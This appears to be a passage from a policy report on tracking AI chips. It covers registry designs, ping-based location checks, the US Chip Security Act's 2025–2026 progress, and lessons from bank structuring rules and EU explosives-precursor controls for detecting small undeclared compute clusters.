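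These calculations assume that every missing chip is suspicious, but honest owners also make mistakes. If 2% of entries were wrong because people had moved offices and forgotten to report it, 300 checks would find about six missing chips without any wrongdoing. If dishonest owners had hidden another 1%, the expected number would rise to nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. Inspectors would have to trace each missing chip before drawing a conclusion.

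Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. Inspectors should also test the keys of at least some chips, to catch replicas like those in the Super Micro case.

### Costs, objections and replies

CNAS estimated that a registry and inspection programme would cost about $11 million a year, most of it for three central staff and one in each of thirty offices. CNAS says the programme could check 30,000 chips a year, but the estimate covers only 500 checks. At $200 each, 30,000 checks would raise the total to nearly $17 million, which is still very little compared with the value of the chips. That total excludes the time owners would spend on reports, and a programme with enough home visits to deter small owners would cost more.

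Inspections should not disrupt data centres much. CNAS expected hardware failures to cause ten to a hundred times as many chip replacements as its inspections would. At the measured failure rate of 0.45%, failures would lead to nine replacements per 2,000 chips, compared with one inspection. That ratio is slightly below CNAS's range, but failures would still be much more common than inspections.

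Registering twenty million chips seems feasible, since American states already register more than ten times as many motor vehicles. Large companies own most of the chips and could send their inventories in bulk. Small owners would need more attention, because they might sell a server once in five years and not know that they had to report the sale.

Second-hand sales would be easier to track if honest owners benefited from keeping their registry entries correct. Online marketplaces could refuse to list a server without a registry number, and manufacturers could limit repairs and software updates to registered owners. These measures would not stop a buyer and seller who both wanted to avoid the registry. But the seller would have a good reason not to make an unrecorded sale, because they would remain responsible for a chip that an inspector might later ask to see.

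The chips that people already own are a more serious problem. When Shavit wrote in 2023, the industry had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments might not have been able to find some of them. The total is now over 20 million, and every year of delay adds millions more to the initial search. The declarations and inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose should work for large data centres. A government could register the remaining chips when they were next sold or repaired, and offer an amnesty to owners who missed the deadline. It would never find every chip, and Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

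Some buyers will lie about their address or use a front company, and random inspections would expose few of them. A false entry can still help investigators later. If a technician reports three servers in a basement and the registry lists two of them at another address, prosecutors have a written false statement to use as evidence.

Privacy objections would be very strong if the registry covered ordinary computers. Shavit calls the surveillance of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and leaves out gaming cards. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so a registry of these chips alone would affect few private citizens. The draft agreement's definition of an AI chip is much too broad for this purpose because it includes graphics processors. A registry should instead have a published list of data-centre models.

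Another concern is what a government would later do with the registry. Convergence Analysis says that registration alone restricts nobody but would make it easier to limit how much computing power an organisation may own. People who favour such limits see this as an advantage, while it gives opponents of the limits good reason to oppose the registry too. A law could restrict use of the data to finding undeclared clusters and smuggled chips, but a later legislature could change the law.

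A company's chip purchases can also reveal its plans. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Belfield would therefore limit data-centre inspections to the largest clusters and have inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could remove sensitive storage and send the hardware to a neutral site. The registry would not need to record what a chip computes. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of how many chips the largest companies own, but smaller companies would have more to lose because their rivals know less about them.

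A leak from the registry would be most dangerous for small owners, because thieves could learn which ordinary offices contain servers worth $280,000. The authority could reduce this risk by keeping names and addresses in separate databases and showing most officials only the totals.

### Registering only some chips, or sealing the records

A government could get part of the benefit with a more limited registry. The next table shows whether officials would see that someone with three eight-chip H100 servers has 24 chips in total, assuming that all required entries are truthful and name the ultimate owner.

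| What the registry covers | Buys three new servers | Buys three old servers from small owners | Already had three servers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only chips made after the start | Yes | No | No |
| Only sales of more than eight chips | No | No | No |
| Only transfers after the start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chips that owners register voluntarily | If the buyer cooperates | If the buyer cooperates | If the owner cooperates |

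Registering only new chips would be the simplest to start, because manufacturers could do most of the work. But it would do little about small purchases. The buyer of even one B200 server has to declare it, so the servers that people can own freely and then combine are mostly of the H100's generation or older, and a registry of new chips would leave these out. It would become more complete as the old chips wore out, which could take three to six years.

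A registry of only large sales would fail because a buyer could keep each order below the threshold. If it recorded only sales of more than eight chips, it would miss all of the investor's purchases. Lowering the threshold to one H100-equivalent, as in Scher and colleagues' notes, would capture those purchases but also most of the market. A threshold based on each buyer's total purchases would still require records of small sales.

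Recording every transfer, including transfers of old chips, seems the best compromise for finding people who buy chips a few at a time. Every server purchase involves a transfer, so the registry could start without the locations of all existing chips. CNAS has drafted rule text for transfer notices on exported chips, and Articles V and VI of the draft agreement, read literally, already require the inspectorate to approve every transfer. The registry would mainly miss owners who already had enough servers for a cluster and brought them together without buying more.

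Any of these registries could keep its records sealed until officials had a specific reason to open them. A seller would send the buyer's tax number to an independent body, which would use a secret key to turn it into a code. The same tax number would always produce the same code, so registry staff could add up a buyer's chips without knowing who the buyer was. If the total passed sixteen chips, they could ask a court to order the independent body to reveal the name. If the codes were made without a secret key, a thief who stole the records could calculate the code for every company in the country and look for matches.

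Sealing would protect ordinary owners well, but it would make related buyers harder to spot. The investor's three companies have different tax numbers, so each would get its own code, with eight chips under it. To count all 24 chips together, the registry would need a code for the person who controls each company, and the independent body would have to check the buyer's answer about who that is against ownership records.

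Voluntary registration would be the least intrusive approach. A government could encourage it by buying old chips from owners, or by hosting them in a monitored data centre that owners could use remotely. Someone secretly collecting chips would refuse, but the programme could still make collecting harder by removing chips from the second-hand market. Buying 40,000 H100s, 1% of the Hopper chips Nvidia has sold outside China, would cost $1 billion at their original price of $25,000 each. The government should pay less than that for used chips, and buy only chips made before it announced the programme, so that nobody could profit by buying new ones to sell to it. Hosting would probably be cheaper, but it would not suit a hospital that must keep patient records in its own building.

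*The Closing Window* proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead. This would keep new chips with a few large owners, whom governments can track much more easily. But a sales limit would burden an engineering firm that needs its own server far more than a registry would, because it could stop the firm from having the server at all. With a registry, the firm might spend an hour filling in a form when it buys or moves the server.

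## Location checks on chips and the US Chip Security Act

Chip owners report the addresses in a chip registry, so someone has to check that they are correct. CNAS estimated that a physical check costs $200 per chip, so researchers have looked for ways to check locations remotely. The United States may soon require some form of location check on exported chips, because congressional negotiators have put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill.

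### From a delay to a distance

The best-developed remote method is ping-based location verification. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key to prove its identity, then returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an answer in advance. The server times the exchange. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can use the delay to work out the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

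The limit comes from the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. If the round trip takes t seconds and light travels c kilometres per second, the chip can be at most c × t ÷ 2 kilometres from the server. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the whole route were fibre, the chip would be within about 1,000 km. It is usually nearer, because cables bend, routers take time to forward messages and the chip takes time to sign. If these delays used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the remaining 6 would allow only 600 km of fibre. But an authority that wants proof should use 1,500 km, since a smuggler could send part of the reply by microwave link, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

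Suppose a chip's papers list its location as Singapore. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther. Ruling out China is harder for a chip listed in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. The chip would have to reply to a server in Hanoi within about one millisecond, and routing delays alone could take that long. Several servers in different directions can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

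An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Forwarding the challenge to a chip hidden in another country does not help, because the signal still has to travel there and back. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and put a copy near the server, or tamper with the server or its clock.

Satellite navigation is more precise than pings, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore favours pings, which it expects to need only new software. It estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both estimates are tiny compared with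 the value of the chips, but they are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system uses existing computers, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud.

### Why pings would miss three servers in a basement

CNAS recommended location software in 2025 so that owners could prove their chips were not in China. The software uses pings to estimate a chip's distance from a server, with a margin of many kilometres. Pings suit that purpose because a single chip in the wrong country is already a violation. They are less suited to detecting an undeclared cluster, which breaks the rules only because of how many chips are together, since each ping locates one chip too roughly to show whether others are beside it.

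According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to separate nearby data centres reliably. A circle with a radius of 20 miles has twice the area of Greater London. To distinguish two rooms ten metres apart, the server would have to detect a difference of a tenth of a microsecond in round-trip time. Ordinary internet delays vary by far more than that from one message to the next, so a better clock would not solve the problem.

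The investor with three companies bought all three servers in one city. Pings would place the 24 chips in or near that city both while they were in separate offices and after they moved to the basement, so every chip would pass every check without any cheating.

Pings would be more useful against someone who collected servers from distant cities. If a registry listed one server each in Seattle, Denver and Miami, and all three began answering from around Denver, officials would know that two of the entries were out of date. This is one reason IAPS recommends combining pings with a registry. The pings would not show, however, whether the three servers were in one room or in three offices.

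To find that out, they would need other data, all of which would be more intrusive than a ping.

| Extra data | What it could show | How an owner could defeat it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared address for each chip | Three servers at one address | By declaring the old offices | Officials hold a list of where valuable hardware is |
| The network address of each reply | Three servers behind one internet connection | By giving each server its own connection, or routing replies through another office | The record can show when machines are running and when they move |
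| Delays between the chips themselves | Servers close enough to answer each other within microseconds | By blocking the test messages | Officials learn which machines a company runs together |
| A visit | The number of servers in the room | By moving them beforehand | Inspectors enter private premises |

Network addresses are the most attractive addition to the distance check because a landmark server already receives one with every reply. Checking them would catch careless owners but also produce many false alarms, since unrelated firms in a shared office or commercial data centre may use the same connection. An owner could evade the address check by routing replies through another office in the same city, which would add too little delay to fail the distance check.

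Looking for clusters also removes a privacy safeguard that works for export control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A company can do this when it only has to check whether each chip is in a permitted country. But if the investor's servers contained chips from different designers, no single company's data would show the total. Somebody would have to collect the locations of lawful chips from every designer and group the chips by owner, which would amount to a chip registry with automatic updates.

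Besides responding to pings, firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could in principle report how many other chips that chip was working with, or limit the number. This would address clusters directly, but owners would have to accept software that monitored or restricted how they used their own machines. Scher and colleagues rated firmware tracking as unreliable for clusters of 16 or 100 chips.

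### The Georgetown comparison

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most thorough comparison of methods. Feldgoise described its findings in an interview with Tavenner. It examines five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic geolocation, which includes satellite navigation, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

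They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. This weakens the case for CNAS's mail-in checks. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets all four.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them, because pings are much less expensive. By a rough calculation, checking all 20.2 million AI chips with the most expensive version of IAPS's server network would cost about 62 cents per chip per year, excluding software and follow-up, compared with CNAS's figure of $200 for one inspection. CSET therefore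 prefers pings and would use inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Feldgoise writes that location checks would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. Pings also don't show who is using a chip or for what, so they wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's user and use as things to verify separately from its location.

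CSET's ranking also doesn't apply to small domestic clusters, because it depends on counting diverted chips. If three servers are moved across town to a basement, they are still in the right country, so pings would not reveal the move however much was spent on them, but an inspector who visited the basement would see the servers. A regime concerned with clusters could still use pings to help choose which small owners to visit, starting with those whose chips had stopped responding or had responded from the wrong region.

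### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster, John Moolenaar and others sponsored a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill applied to products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. Exporters would have to equip these products with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

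The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. It still covered chips that companies exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but gave the Commerce Department more time. The table compares the deadlines, using the passages Rehman quotes. The last column assumes the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date |
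|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report failed checks, under a new rule | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

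Commerce could act before these deadlines. The committee also told it to use techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law, which rules out waiting for a new generation of hardware and favours software and inspections.

The March text lets Commerce choose from about four kinds of mechanism, any one of which would be enough. They include pings and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, and Newsroom America also lists statements from companies about where their chips are. If Commerce settled for paperwork and scheduled visits, the law could take effect without pings or landmark servers. This is a serious weakness, because Super Micro's auditors visited warehouses full of replicas.

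The rule on failed checks is stricter than the May 2025 duty to report credible evidence of diversion. Under the March text, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, though they would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding could lead to a report even without evidence of diversion. The rule would make the checks much more useful, but BIS would probably also receive many reports caused by broken network cards.

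The bill moved quickly in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Negotiators needed no other approval after his, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal writes that the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough.

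On 8 December negotiators released the text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chip-making machines. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

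Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said that any chip leaving the country should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Pings can provide about that level of detail. The Act doesn't cover domestic chips. A government that later wanted to monitor them could reuse the software and landmark servers but would need a new law.

### The dispute over feasibility

The bill has supporters in both parties and outside Congress. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls its approach measured and cites the $2.5 billion Super Micro case as proof that current enforcement is inadequate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would also help exporters, because BIS could approve more sales without allowing large-scale diversion if it could see where chips went.

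The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and to have experts study their feasibility before legislating. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had said something different in private. He recalled its representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself, because he sponsors the bill and has an interest in its seeming practical, but Nvidia's own product supports it.

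In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a product that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool would help customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 chips.

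It is therefore hard to defend calling location checks infeasible for new chips in connected data centres, and fairer to call them untested. The hundred thousand chips are about half a per cent of the world's 20.2 million, and most of their owners presumably volunteered. Willing customers are much easier to monitor than smugglers. Voltgrid News also notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no penalty for customers who refuse.

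Nvidia's public account of smuggling has changed too. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing them. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) traces the change to how Nvidia grew, by selling to anyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. Location checks would give Nvidia that knowledge and more responsibility for acting on it.

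Some objections concern trust more than engineering. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company said its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. Pings require neither, since they do not reveal the data a chip is processing or let anyone turn it off. The Action Fund replies similarly to people who compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device built to let the American government read messages. Foreign buyers may still dislike an American chip that reports its location, and some might choose Huawei's chips instead, though Transformer judged in 2025 that these remained far behind.

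Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Honest buyers would also bear some of the burden. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, complaining that vetted customers in Malaysia already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under BIS's November rules. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

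Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman wants faster deadlines as well as unpredictable inspections. Foster himself plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

### Chips already sold and chips kept offline

Location checks work best for new chips. Many older chips already have the necessary key, and IAPS estimates that Nvidia could roll out the software in as little as six months. But a chip in a customer's building gets new firmware only if the customer installs it, so for most chips already sold, taking part would be voluntary. The March text would cover an old chip only if its owner exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, so an H100 that stayed with its owner, in the US or abroad, could keep its old firmware.

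According to a report relayed by Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence's attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself, works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The demonstration on H100s suggests that the limit comes from the product, not the older hardware. If Nvidia doesn't extend attestation to older chips, it will be missing where it would help most in detecting small clusters, on the older servers that the draft agreement lets people hold without a declaration.

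A government could require the update whenever an old server changed hands, or pay owners to install it. Free repairs might persuade many honest owners, but someone secretly collecting servers would keep the old firmware. Officials could not distinguish that person from the many owners who had never heard of the update.

A chip without an outside network connection cannot answer a ping, and a small cluster can train models without such a connection. Some owners have good reasons to stay offline. For example, a hospital may want to protect patient records, and a laboratory may want to protect confidential work.

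The authority could ask owners about silent chips. Suppose small owners have 30,000 servers and 2% of them are silent in a given month because they are in storage, under repair or on isolated networks. Officials would have to ask about 600 servers and would find it hard to pick out three that belonged to a hidden cluster. If each owner had to arrange an exemption in advance and accept an occasional visit, officials would have far fewer servers to ask about. Foster's licence might go further by making a silent chip useless, but if a chip needed the licence only to join a network, an offline cluster could run without it.

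Officials cannot use pings to distinguish the basement from the three offices, so the investor would be safer leaving the servers connected and answering every ping. Disconnecting them would make sense only if officials also collected network addresses, and then three servers registered to companies with the same owner would stop responding in the same month.

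## Suspicious-purchase reports in banking and explosives control

The investor with three companies kept each purchase small, just as people who want to hide large sums of cash break up their bank transactions to avoid a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares these bank customers with developers who divide up computing work to avoid regulation. American banks have dealt with such customers for half a century, and European shops have a similar problem with chemicals that people can turn into explosives. In both cases the law combines compulsory records with reports of suspicious customers.

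### Two kinds of bank report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require reports from banks, casinos and other financial businesses, which send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The more common kind is the currency transaction report, or cash report. A bank must file one when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the reason is innocent. The report identifies the person at the counter and anyone that person is acting for.

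A suspicious-activity report depends on the bank's judgement. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer is trying to keep a cash transaction from being reported. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

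This duty applies even if the customer only attempted the transaction. American export law is weaker because a chip seller with doubts about a customer can drop the sale without reporting it. The buyer can then go to another distributor, who won't know about the first one's doubts. Making chip sellers report refused orders would cost little and could give officials a name before the buyer had any chips.

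Financial businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The cash reports alone outnumber the world's 20.2 million AI chips, so the number of entries is a weak reason to oppose a chip registry.

### Splitting a deposit

Since 1987 banks have had to add up a person's cash transactions each day, including those at different branches. If someone pays in $4,000 at each of three branches of one bank on the same day, the bank must report $12,000. If the same person uses three banks, or one bank on three different days, no bank has to file a cash report.

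The law deals with this gap by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The offence, called structuring, covers any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The customer with three banks is guilty even though no bank received more than $4,000, and even if the money was honestly earned.

A government could create a similar offence for chips, which the investor would commit by using three distributors to keep the purchases out of a report. Prosecutors would still have to prove that purpose, but a reporting threshold can help produce the evidence. Many banks told Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that customers who don't want to give their details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank may then have to report the customer as suspicious. If chip buyers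 had to fill in a form for any order above eight chips, a seller could likewise report a customer who saw the form and cut an order from sixteen to eight.

The drawback is that banks file many reports about people who may have done nothing wrong. FinCEN counted over 500,000 structuring reports in 2023 about transactions below the threshold, roughly one in nine suspicious-activity reports. A shop that deposits $9,500 in takings every evening can look just like a customer avoiding the threshold. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that a Treasury under secretary had criticised the time and money banks spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses.

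A purchase at or just below the limit would be an even weaker sign of wrongdoing with chips, because two standard H100 servers reach the limit exactly. Sellers would have to look for other signs, such as a changed order or a customer who won't say where the first server is.

### Who can combine the records

A bank can add up only the transactions it handles, just as a distributor knows only its own sales. FinCEN puts the reports of about 335,000 filers into one database, which 464 agencies can search. But the database contains only what those filers report, so three $4,000 deposits at three different banks do not appear in it unless someone at one of the banks becomes suspicious and files a report.

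Banks are also allowed to share information with each other if they suspect money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do this, but only about 65,000 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. Chip sellers guard their customer lists closely, so voluntary sharing would probably not achieve much more among them than it has among banks.

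Investigators can instead use FinCEN to send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject.

This method would suit small chip purchases well because sellers would keep their own records and officials would not need a central list of innocent owners. If a technician reported the three servers in the basement, officials could find every purchase by sending all distributors one request naming the investor and the three companies. But they would need those names first, so they could use such requests only to confirm a suspicion they already had.

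### How often investigators use the reports

Investigators never look at most cash reports. Financial businesses filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4% of them in FinCEN's system. Some agencies also download the reports into their internal systems. Counting both kinds of access, GAO found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during fiscal 2023.

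These figures are only a rough guide to how useful the reports are, because an investigator can read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, and a bulk download counts as access to thousands of reports even if nobody reads them. GAO estimates that 91% of agencies with direct access consider cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. The criminal investigation branch of the American tax authority, the IRS (2026), searched FinCEN's data in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025.

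Cash reports rarely start a case, however. Between 2020 and 2022, about 35 IRS investigations a year began with one, or roughly one for every 600,000 reports. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new IRS investigations originated in a report to FinCEN, about nine-tenths of them in a suspicious-activity report and one-tenth in a cash report. Since fewer suspicious-activity reports are filed, each one was more than forty times as likely as a cash report to start an IRS investigation.

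Even so, most suspicious-activity reports probably produce no results. People under investigation in five major FBI programmes appeared in at most about 20,000 of the 4.8 million reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4%. Some of the rest were not false alarms, since other agencies also use the reports and some concern real crimes that nobody pursued. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require agencies to record the outcome of each report, which few do.

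The low use of the cash reports is a poor guide to how much a chip registry would be used. A large cash deposit is usually lawful, and a report of one is of little use until an investigator has a suspect, whereas a registry's totals could lead investigators to an owner whom nobody suspected.

GAO's findings support asking for less information. Banks find supplying a customer's industry code burdensome, and about three-quarters of agencies rarely or never use it. A record of chips could likewise leave out anything that doesn't help officials find or count them.

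### Where to set the threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of cash reports that year by 65%. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies think an increase would make it harder for them to fight crime.

Congress and the Treasury are nevertheless considering changes to the reporting thresholds. The bill *H. R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which a House committee sent to the full House in March, would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and the threshold for most suspicious-activity reports to $10,000, according to BillTrack50. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the thresholds.

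In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department might also consider how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). That idea could work fairly well for chips, because a buyer who spreads purchases among many sellers will be a new customer to most of them.

A fixed threshold for chips would become outdated much faster than the one for cash. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the value of $10,000 by a factor of seven. At the recent pace of improvement in chips, the number of chips that fit under a fixed limit on computing speed would fall by the same factor in just over four years. Regulators would soon receive reports about very small purchases. Congress may raise the limit for cash, but regulators could not safely raise the one for chips, because training methods are improving too.

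### The $200 order and small sellers

FinCEN tried a much lower threshold in March 2025. It ordered money-services businesses, such as currency exchanges and money-transfer shops, in 30 ZIP codes of Texas and California near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $200 or more. The order did not apply to banks. A Texas trade association and ten businesses sued, claiming that the paperwork would cripple them, drive away customers and give banks an unfair advantage, according to Midpage's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025).

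After the first order expired in September 2025, FinCEN issued another with a threshold of $1,000, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order for businesses* (2026). A small California business had also sued, and a court temporarily barred FinCEN from enforcing the border order in the Southern District of California. A federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one on 13 July 2026, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports.

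The majority thought the business would probably suffer irreparable harm from the work involved and from losing customers wary of the reports. The dissenting judge objected that the business had not provided enough financial detail (Financial Services Perspectives (2026)). These cases are therefore better evidence that a low threshold will provoke lawsuits than of how much it costs small firms.

The cost of filing each report in banking suggests that chip sellers could afford to file similar ones. FinCEN's estimates imply that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file, but several banks and credit unions told GAO it costs them between $10 and $81. Even $81 would be about 0.03% of the price of an eight-chip H100 server.

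The fixed costs of training staff and learning the rules are harder on small firms. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reports that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in an earlier GAO review, and less than 1% at the three largest. A reseller who sold two servers a year would have few sales to spread these costs over. The authority could help by providing a free online form and answering questions. It should not repeat the border order's mistake of requiring reports from small firms but not their large competitors, since buyers might then switch to the firms that don't have to report.

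Exemptions might save less work than they seem to. Banks can exempt some business customers from cash reports, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that their banks seldom do, because claiming an exemption takes longer and carries more legal risk than filing the report. A chip seller that had to document why a hospital qualified for an exemption would probably just report the sale.

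### Chemicals that people can turn into explosives

Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, according to a European Commission report on the EU's controls on explosives precursors. These are chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be ingredients of a bomb. The current controls, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), have applied since February 2021.

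Members of the public may not buy, own or use the most dangerous of these, the restricted precursors, above set concentrations. Each country can choose to license some of them up to a higher concentration, but no EU country can license the others to the public. The authorities must screen applicants before issuing a licence, including for criminal convictions, according to EUbusiness. Businesses that need a restricted precursor for their work can buy it without a licence, but they must tell the seller who they are, what they do and what they want it for. The seller must keep this information for 18 months.

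The rules on reporting suspicious transactions cover a longer list of regulated precursors, including acetone, a common ingredient in nail-polish remover. Anyone can buy acetone, and the shop doesn't have to record the sale. But if a customer can't plausibly explain what it is for, wants an unusual amount or refuses to show identification, the shop may have to report the transaction as suspicious. It must do so within 24 hours of reaching that judgment, even if it refused the sale.

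How fast a chip seller needs to report depends on the size of the purchase. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the draft agreement's main training limit, so the 30 days that banks have to report would be soon enough. A thousand H100s could reach the limit in 12 days, so the 24-hour rule is the better model for orders of that size.

Sellers also have to record each purchase of a restricted precursor on the customer's licence, so a second shop can see what the customer bought at the first without either shop sharing its files. A digital purchase card could do the same for chips. If the investor had bought all three servers on one card, the third distributor would have seen that the investor already had sixteen chips. The card would have to belong to the investor rather than to each company.

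Online marketplaces must also have procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions. This precedent is particularly useful for second-hand servers. If a person buys one server from each of three small owners through the same website, none of the owners knows the buyer, but the website's operator can see all three purchases in one account.

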